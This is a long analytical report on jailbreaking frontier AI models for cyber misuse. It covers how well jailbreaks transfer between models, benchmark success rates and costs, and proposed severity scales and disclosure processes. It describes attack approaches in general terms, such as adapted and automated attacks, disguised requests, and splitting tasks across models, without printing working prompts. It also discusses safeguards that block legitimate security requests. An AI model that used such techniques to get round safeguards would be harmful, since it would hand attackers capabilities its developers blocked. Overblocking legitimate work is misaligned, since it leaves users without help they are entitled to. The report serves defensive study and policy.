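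Neither the US nor the UK government appears to have published a new test of Fable's cyber safeguards since June. The UK's AISI has published two tests of OpenAI's models, but it switched off their cyber safeguards for both. In September, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examined whether a model would attack targets outside its assignment. In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) tested the two models on AISI's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke through in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If Fable's underlying model has improved in a similar way, a jailbreak that took experts several days to find would be more useful to an attacker now than it was in June.

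## Do jailbreaks carry over to other versions and other companies' models?

People who say that jailbreaks "transfer" can mean three things. Some mean that a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards also works word for word on another model. Others mean that an attacker can adapt the same approach to a new model with some work. And some mean only that every model has a jailbreak, even if each needs a different one.

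In a case like the one Amazon reported, a jailbreak of Fable 5 immediately exposes other companies' models if the same prompts work on them unchanged. If each model needs its own jailbreak, the other models may be just as weak, but an attacker has to start again with each one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The same prompt works unchanged | The same text, tried on both models, and proof that the second model refuses the plain request |
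| The approach works after adaptation | How long the adaptation took and how well the result worked, ideally compared with starting from nothing |
| Every model has some jailbreak | A successful attack on each model, by any method |

Testing the request without the jailbreak is especially important in vulnerability research, because developers block different requests. If a second model allows the request anyway, its answer can't show whether the jailbreak works on it. The same problem arises between versions of one model. Fable 5 blocked many searches for flaws in source code that Fable 5.1 allows, so a prompt that counted as a jailbreak in June could be an ordinary request by September.

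### The same prompt, unchanged

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that some attack prompts carried over from one model to another. An attacker could therefore develop such a prompt on a model running on their own computer, where nobody monitors them, and then use it on a commercial service.

In later tests, jailbreaks often failed to carry over to other models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 work but reports that attacks tuned to one model or family don't always work well on a wider range of models. The researchers also couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. One possible reason is that newer models resist older attacks. Another is that some papers had counted any answer short of a refusal as a success.

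Still, some jailbreaks do work on a model's next version. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, took a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor and tried it on V4-Pro. It worked unchanged, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). Across the whole test, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area, including cyberattacks.

Fable 5 did much better in a test before its launch, when an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on it and all of them failed. Anthropic reports that the partner found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it had tested, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 30 jailbreaks worked on those models, and some may no longer work on any model.

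Thirty is also a small sample, and some jailbreaks from 0DIN's larger catalogue did work on Fable 5. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried far more prompts, but they all came from six fixed ways of disguising a request. Its paper, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports 80 successes in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 in the same number on Fable 5. Cybersecurity requests accounted for 21 of the successes on Opus 4.8 and none of those on Fable 5.

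Whether an old prompt still works seems to depend mostly on how thoroughly the target model's developer has trained its safeguards on public jailbreaks. A secret prompt may carry over more easily, since no developer has had a chance to train against it.

### The same approach, adapted

The best-documented case in vulnerability research is Trajectory Labs' Firefox attack. The testers took five days to adapt it from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The approach carried over, but only between two versions of one company's safeguards and for that one task. Anthropic doesn't say how long the original attack took, so we can't tell how much time the testers saved by starting from it.

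The same company had less success adapting a published technique, so an attacker who borrows an approach from elsewhere can put in days of expert work and get much less than they hoped for.

The Italian institute also ran two kinds of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In both, an attacking model writes a new prompt for each request, and in one it also revises the prompt based on the target's answers. The results therefore show how well an approach carries over when software adapts the prompts.

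| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories of harm | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Exploit development only | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |

In cybersecurity, the approach mostly failed to carry over from Opus 4.8 to the Fable models. Out of roughly 1,450 attempts on each model, it succeeded 134 times on Opus 4.8, 4 times on Fable 5 and 17 times on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's own automated attacker also did far worse on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8.

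Across all categories, though, the newest of the three models was the easiest to break. Fable 5.1 was weak mainly on subjects such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, while Opus 4.8 was weak on technical ones such as ransomware and exploits. An attacker who knows one model's weaknesses can't assume that the same company's next model shares them.

The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than it looks in the table. The institute attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the increase, and it has not repeated the Fable 5 test with that model. It maintains that there was a rise but does not vouch for its size. In cybersecurity, the increase is only 13 successes.

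Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, the attack that learns from the target's replies succeeded about equally often on both, 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. These two rates cover all ten categories, so they may not hold for cybersecurity, but they suggest that much of Fable 5's resistance to this attack came from stopping conversations. That is still real protection, because an attacker can't use an empty answer.

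### What a jailbreak costs at each company

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI compared flagship models from four companies under nearly identical conditions (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They collected 67 common jailbreaking techniques, most from public sources, and rebuilt many of them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts already circulating. They combined the techniques into 1,500 jailbreaks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

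The researchers tried all 1,500 on a few requests per model and kept only the promising ones for larger tests. They called a jailbreak universal if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one risk area. This standard is easier to meet than Anthropic's, because every request was made in a short chat and the model never had to complete a long attack.

The random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's set contained 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set contained any for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

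To compare the models, the researchers estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each one

They assumed an attacker who tries each jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and runs about 100 tests on the rest. They also adjusted for near-identical jailbreaks.

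| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

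"Over $14,200" means that the researchers found no universal jailbreak. They are 95% confident that if one exists, finding it this way would cost at least that much. The figure comes from the size of the test, so it is the same wherever they found none, and it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

The models' ranking by price matters more than the exact prices, because the researchers found the same ranking under every assumption they tried. If an attacker skipped the quick first check, for example, a cyber jailbreak would cost $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

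The leaderboard is also some of the best evidence on whether prompts work unchanged on different companies' models, because every model was tested on the same set. The expert wrote 500 jailbreaks, of which 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those add up to 616, so at least 116 must have worked on both, though perhaps in different risk areas. None of the 500 worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Unchanged prompts can evidently carry over between companies when both models have weak safeguards, but they fail when the second model's safeguards are strong.

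Upgrading a model doesn't necessarily fix its vulnerability to jailbreaks. The expert's set included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on the older Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas, including cyber, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Excluding biology, cyber was the most expensive area in which to jailbreak both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference between cyber and the other areas is small compared with the difference between companies. The cyber results are fairly reliable. When people checked a sample of the automated judgments, they found that the software had missed 11.4% of the successful cyber jailbreaks and had not counted any of the 92 failures as successes.

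However, the cyber requests cover stolen passwords, denial of service, data theft, malware, network intrusion and gaining extra privileges on a system. They don't cover finding vulnerabilities. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a jailbreak could count as successful even if the advice it produced wouldn't work.

The leaderboard excludes attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because these cost too much to run at this scale. This explains how Fable 5 could withstand every attack in the test even though the UK institute's red-teamers had found a jailbreak for it within hours. The leaderboard measures resistance to common, fixed attacks, the minimum a developer should achieve.

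### Open-weight models

MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models but none of the closed models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. For the study, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests across 11 kinds of harm, first plainly and then in disguised forms based on known jailbreaks. Across the 11 attacks they report, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones.

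The change varied widely between models. Under attack, the unsafe rate rose by about 21 percentage points for the three small models, from Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba, and by 3.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It fell for three other large models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues don't know why it fell. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the software judging the answers may have made mistakes.

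The software missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones in a set that people had also judged. It must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark itself, because flagging 37.9% of them would have pushed the overall unsafe rate far above 18.65%. Its error rate on the benchmark is unknown, so the benchmark's percentages are approximate.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is hard to take as a sign of strength, because FAR.AI had broken the same model almost every time in May. Attackers will use whichever attack works, so a reassuring average over 11 attacks can be misleading if a twelfth nearly always succeeds.

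A model that refuses almost all direct harmful requests can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. In a later test, described in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used one short, reusable piece of text. The jailbreak worked in every area they tested, including cyberattacks.

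The MLCommons benchmark has no separate cybersecurity category. The nearest is probably non-violent crime, where unsafe answers rose from 8.85% to 20.45%. This increase is weak evidence about hacking and even weaker evidence about vulnerability research.

### Trying another model

FAR.AI concludes from its leaderboard that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Such an attacker only has to pay for the cheapest jailbreak available. In the July results, a universal cyber jailbreak cost $206 for anyone willing to use Grok 4.5, however much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on their safeguards. Switching models would not have helped in biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

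Before 2026, companies' models already differed widely in how long they took to jailbreak. In December 2025, Davies said that the UK institute's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. The time varied even more by subject. The team spent around five hours getting one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes getting it to help with other kinds of harm.

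The subtitle of the leaderboard's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", which is a slight overstatement. The leaderboard measures how easily each model can be jailbroken, but an attacker also needs the model's help to be good. If only the best-guarded model can do the task, easy access to a less capable one isn't enough. The argument is strongest for tasks that many models can do, some of which other models will do without a jailbreak.

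The gaps may have changed since July, because companies have released new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November, the estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Robustness varied so much by subject in the UK tests that these figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks for cyber tasks.

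A model can also do well in tests that use only harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a newer index that is meant to correct for this by combining resistance to common jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless questions. Fable 5 blocks many legitimate security requests on purpose, so measuring that willingness could change how the models compare for security work.

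### Are stronger models harder to jailbreak?

More capable models were only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks in a competition that the UK institute ran with Gray Swan. Davies compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on the GPQA science questions and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.097), which means that capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. Davies attributes most of the recent progress to companies' deliberate work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

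Data from F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) are consistent with this. F5 sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. In August, it gave Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 a 97.40. Opus 5, which was nearly as capable as Fable 5 on F5's measure, scored only 94.68.

A more capable model can be either harder or easier to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, because they have more chance to detect that something is wrong. But Maple and colleagues point out that a weak model may give a harmless answer because it can't interpret a disguised request. A stronger model can interpret the request and may comply, unless its safety training covers that disguise.

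Davies's data are from 2025, before Fable 5 existed. In FAR.AI's test, the most capable models were also among the most robust. Timm and colleagues credit this to the layered safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had been building for more than a year, so the result doesn't show that capability protected the models.

### Vulnerability research

For vulnerability research, the best-supported claim is that every model has some jailbreak. By December 2025, the UK institute had jailbroken every model it had tried. Its red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by launch, so the claim holds for that model only if non-universal jailbreaks count.

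There is less evidence that a jailbreak approach for this kind of work carries over to another model after being adapted. Trajectory Labs did this once, for one browser exploit, on a stand-in model from the same company. The Italian institute's automated attacks suggest that moving from Opus to Fable is hard, and its requests included developing exploits but not searching for vulnerabilities. No public test has tried a vulnerability-research jailbreak from one company's model on another company's model.

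Evidence is most limited for jailbreak prompts that work unchanged on another model. FAR.AI showed that prompts can carry over this way between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cyber tasks it used are close enough to vulnerability research that the same is probably true there, but nobody has published a test of it. Amazon's report doesn't show it either, because other models could do the same tasks without a jailbreak.

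Such a test would be fairly easy to judge. Researchers could give several companies' models the same program with a hidden flaw and ask for the flaw and an exploit, first without a jailbreak and then with the same jailbreak for each model. Software can check whether an exploit works, which would avoid the judging errors that make the MLCommons figures so uncertain.

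## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

Every frontier model seems to have some jailbreak, so finding another means little until someone assesses how severe it is. In June 2026, companies and governments had no agreed way to do that, and the dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether to judge the model behind the safeguards or the jailbreak itself.

### Starting from the model

On one view, the severity of a jailbreak depends on which capabilities the safeguards were blocking. If the underlying model can write exploits that few human experts could, anyone who gets past the safeguards has access to a dangerous capability, whatever they do with it.

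The best argument for this view is that a report covers only what the finders tried. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or deliberately planted, so their results can't show whether the same technique would have led Fable 5 to find new ones. Jailbreaks also improve as people work on them, and a grade given to the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 on its first day would have been too low.

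Some theoretical support also comes from a proof that Apostol Vassilev of NIST published in June 2026. According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If so, releasing a model behind safeguards amounts to releasing it without them after a delay. But we can't work out how long the delay is just from knowing that a bypass exists, and a jailbreak that takes years to find is of little use to an attacker.

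### Starting from the result

The other view is that severity depends on how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than he could already do without it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes this view. It argues that because every model is vulnerable in principle, governments should look at how much risk each jailbreak creates.

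If every bypass of a capable model counts as serious, severity ratings can't show which to fix first. An official who holds that view has in effect decided that the model shouldn't be public, and could have decided so before anyone found a jailbreak. Comparing the help a jailbreak unlocks with what existing tools provide also avoids wasted effort, since blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere hinders defenders and barely slows attackers.

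Much of the disagreement comes down to how far one jailbreak is evidence of worse ones. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that attackers could find a serious jailbreak of some model, and then hears of a minor one. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of a minor jailbreak appearing if a serious one is within reach ÷ chance of it appearing if not)

If minor jailbreaks always appear when a serious one is within reach, and 90% of the time when it isn't, finding a minor one should raise the official's estimate that a serious one is within reach from 10% to 11%. If the 90% were 20%, the estimate should rise to 36%. These figures are invented, but Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models, which suggests the smaller rise is more realistic.

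In tests of Anthropic's safeguards, the UK institute's jailbreak became more serious with further work, but Trajectory Labs' jailbreaks for simple tasks failed on other tasks.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

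| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same (0, and scoring stops) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability only (0) | Many different targets or techniques |
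| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | Already public, or nearly as easy to find (full score) |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill the attacker needs at prompting AI models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level exploits but works only for a very skilled prompter would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

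A jailbreak adds less to an attacker's capabilities when the model's output is unreliable. If a model produces ten possible exploits and only an expert can tell which one works, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise.

Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

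log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

On this reading, doubling a jailbreak's breadth doubles its severity, whatever its other features. But a zero on a logarithmic scale represents a small amount rather than none. Without a special rule, a well-known, easy prompt that worked on many tasks but gave attackers nothing new would still score points on three axes. Anthropic therefore stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 when the capability gain is zero.

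Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already led to something very dangerous, such as the discovery of a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic also allows a higher level when a jailbreak relies on a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix, or when it becomes much more dangerous combined with other unfixed findings. These last two grounds depend on what might happen next, so they bring back some of the concern with the model itself.

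*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a website's database, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed with a wider industry proposal. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are very close to those in the July draft, so Anthropic's general approach seems to have gained support among its rivals.

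### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer remotely without a password. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity.

In the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell in December 2021. Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak gives the attacker a capability he couldn't get elsewhere, and its severity is high. If someone jailbreaks a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

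A date earlier in autumn 2021 would fit the assumption in Anthropic's example better, because some attackers already knew about the Log4j flaw by the month the example uses. According to *log4j vulnerability and the complexity of modeling cyber risk*, by Moody's, a security researcher at Alibaba reported the flaw to Log4j's developers on November 24, 2021, and attacks began on December 1.

Log4Shell also shows how the CJS scale differs from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws, on which Log4Shell received a 10.0. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification from FIRST, an international association of security teams, defines the base score by qualities that stay constant over time. A constant score makes sense for the flaw because a server that still runs the flawed version of Log4j is as easy to take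 over as it was in 2021, but a jailbreak that finds the flaw again adds nothing to that danger.

### The Amazon report on the scale

The severity score for the Amazon report depends on whether other available models could have done the same work. Anthropic's tests after the shutdown indicated that they could. Opus 4.8 and models from two rival companies, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all identified the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the exploit demonstration.

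If that is right, the capability gain is zero and the finding gets CJS-0 without being scored on the other axes. The jailbreak might have scored fairly high on some of those. It worked on several vulnerabilities, so its breadth was probably above zero. According to Moussouris, the researchers made requests that defenders make all the time, which suggests that other people could easily have found the technique.

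Anthropic reported that the other models could do the work, but not how often they succeeded or how much help they needed. The jailbreak may still have saved an attacker some time, for example if Fable 5 succeeded at the first attempt and Opus 4.8 needed twenty. According to Mitchell, a jailbreak can count as severe if it substantially reduces the time, expertise or resources that a harmful task needs. A small saving on known flaws would hardly be severe.

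Testing known flaws also can't show what Fable 5 would have found in unfamiliar code. The capability gain would have been high if the technique had reliably led the model to kinds of vulnerability that no other model could find. Anthropic, which reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it has not described any attempt to use the technique on harder targets. Such a test would do the most to resolve the disagreement with someone whose assessment of severity starts from the model.

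The draft lets an assessor raise the level for jailbreaks that take a long time to fix, so Moussouris's argument that nobody could properly fix the behaviour might justify raising it. The draft doesn't make clear whether an assessor can still raise the level once a zero gain has ended the scoring.

### When rival models improve

A jailbreak's severity can fall while the total danger grows. In a hypothetical example, only one company's model can build a certain exploit in January, and very few people know how to jailbreak it. That jailbreak is severe. By December, five companies' models can build the exploit, and two of them will do so without a jailbreak. The original jailbreak now scores zero for severity, but far more people can build the exploit than in January.

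The baseline will keep moving. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that what counts as an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice. This also helps defenders, many of whom will have fixed a flaw by the time every scanner can find it.

The reply to this objection is that the scale measures the danger added by one jailbreak, not the total danger. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, fixing it won't make anyone safer, however dangerous the world has become. This is a good reason to use the scale to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it doesn't make a low score reassuring, and someone still has to track the total danger.

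It is also unclear which tools belong in the baseline. Anthropic's definition lists scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable resources that attackers already have, and its June outline adds weaker AI models. Neither mentions models that help only under a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four models in FAR.AI's July test were cheap to jailbreak. Counting jailbroken rivals means that the company with the weakest safeguards lowers the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks, while excluding them overstates what a jailbreak adds.

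This problem is worse when one technique works on several companies' models, because each company could say that the others' models already give the same help. Assessors could avoid it by comparing the help a jailbroken model gives with what attackers had before the technique appeared.

0DIN gives a higher score to jailbreaks with wider reach. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale from 0 to 10 that takes account of how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the resulting answers are. A technique that works on every company's model is urgent for the industry, even if each company can say that breaking its own model makes little difference.

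### Who does the grading

Developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts them. They also say companies often use unpublished criteria to rate severity, and one company may give its top rating to a finding that another would barely notice. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also says developers dispute the severity of the findings FAR.AI reports.

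The rule that assessors can't lower a score guards against this less than it seems to, because it applies only after someone has judged the capability gain. A developer who wanted to play down a finding could generously estimate what other tools can do, score the gain as zero and end the process there.

In Anthropic's defence, outsiders who have the details of a jailbreak can check capability gain fairly easily by giving other models the same task. Anthropic named the models in its June comparison, but Amazon's report on the jailbreak is not public, so only the few organisations that have it can repeat the comparison. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

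Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Researchers who disagree with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If a company wanted to overrule that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

Resilient Cyber goes further and proposes handing the scale to an independent body, preferably OWASP, which is known for its lists of common security risks and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased, but the worry about companies rating their own products also applies to software makers.

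Independent assessors wouldn't always agree either. The experts who graded proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues often disagreed, and the CJS scale requires similar judgments on four axes. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether different people assign the same CJS level to the same jailbreak.

### When small bypasses add up

The scale grades jailbreaks one at a time, but an attacker can use several. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, 25 jailbreaks at CJS-1 would together be as serious as one at CJS-3. A developer that looked only at the highest level on its list would miss the combined severity of the lower-level jailbreaks.

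Narrow jailbreaks limit an attacker who needs several of them. Suppose an attack has four steps, and at any time there is a 50% chance that a working jailbreak exists for each one. If the chances are independent, all four steps have a working jailbreak only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the chance for each step rises to 90%, all four have one about 66% of the time, even though no single jailbreak has become more severe.

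Anthropic lets assessors raise the severity level when findings are worse in combination. This helps only if the developer knows about all of them, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. It also doesn't help when someone splits a task between models so that no single request looks harmful, as in some of Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1.

### Lessons from software flaws

The security industry has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades. A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be, but not how likely anyone is to exploit it. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* advises organisations to add information about current threats and their own systems, which turns a worst-case severity into an estimate of risk.

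Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says EPSS can give an organisation the same protection with an eighth of the repair work.

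The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because two of its axes concern how quickly a jailbreak could lead to a real attack. It has no axis for whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, but Anthropic considers this when deciding how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. In such a case, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. A jailbreak version of EPSS would need records of real misuse, and developers hold most of them.

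Resilient Cyber also wants the score to reflect where a model runs, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers. This matters more when an outsider takes over a company's own AI system than when someone jailbreaks Fable 5 from his own account, since in the latter case the damage happens on other people's computers.

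A severity score also doesn't measure the drawbacks of a fix. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocks harmless coding requests more often, which is a large drawback when the jailbreak it closes would probably be rated CJS-0. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. This approach would show how such a fix affects legitimate users.

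### A standing government process

CNAS published its proposals on June 26, before Anthropic released its scale and while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Under the proposals, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them along with variants, and test them on models from across the industry. The two would then judge the severity, share information within the government and decide when to make the details public. Testing variants would partly answer the objection that a report covers only what its finders tried.

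CNAS also proposes four axes. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and diffusion is how many people could get or reproduce it. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting help is, with a low rating for abilities that are already available. These three overlap heavily with Anthropic's axes.

The fourth, depth, is CNAS's most useful addition. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a long conversation or agentic task. Limited depth was the main weakness of the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's scale has no axis for depth, though a jailbreak that fails on long tasks would probably score lower on capability gain or ease of weaponization.

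| Scheme | What it rates | Main criteria | Effect when rival tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS draft | Jailbreaks for cyber work | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Severity falls, possibly to zero |
| CNAS proposal | Jailbreaks of any kind | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | The "unlocks" rating falls |
| 0DIN score | Jailbreak techniques | Models and vendors affected, range of subjects, danger of the answers | No direct effect |
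| CVSS base score | Software flaws | Constant qualities of the flaw | None |

Under CNAS's plan, the government's response would depend on the jailbreak's severity. The government could have the developer fix the jailbreak, require users to verify their identity or, in the most severe cases, cut off public access. It could also help protect the systems that attackers would be most likely to target. CAISI and the NSA would have less commercial reason than a developer to rate a jailbreak as low severity, but CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the June controls. Its assessments would be more convincing if it published its reasons.

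CNAS also proposes that the two agencies meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. These meetings could track the total danger, which neither Anthropic's scale nor CNAS's own axes measure directly.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Nobody can judge the severity of a jailbreak that isn't reported, and many AI companies make reporting difficult. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

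Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google has argued that such programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies may have a legal reason to stay silent, since a record that they knew of a danger could help someone who later sues them.

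Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open than its general safety bounty. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They may also report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the programme pays nothing, and someone who has spent weeks on a powerful jailbreak might be able to sell it to criminals.

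In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) consider how the methods for disclosing software flaws could apply to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that they suggest principles for both bounty programmes and disclosure-only programmes. The principles draw on the NCSC's guidance for software and on the institute's experience of testing safeguards and judging a Gray Swan competition. Both agencies think bounties could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

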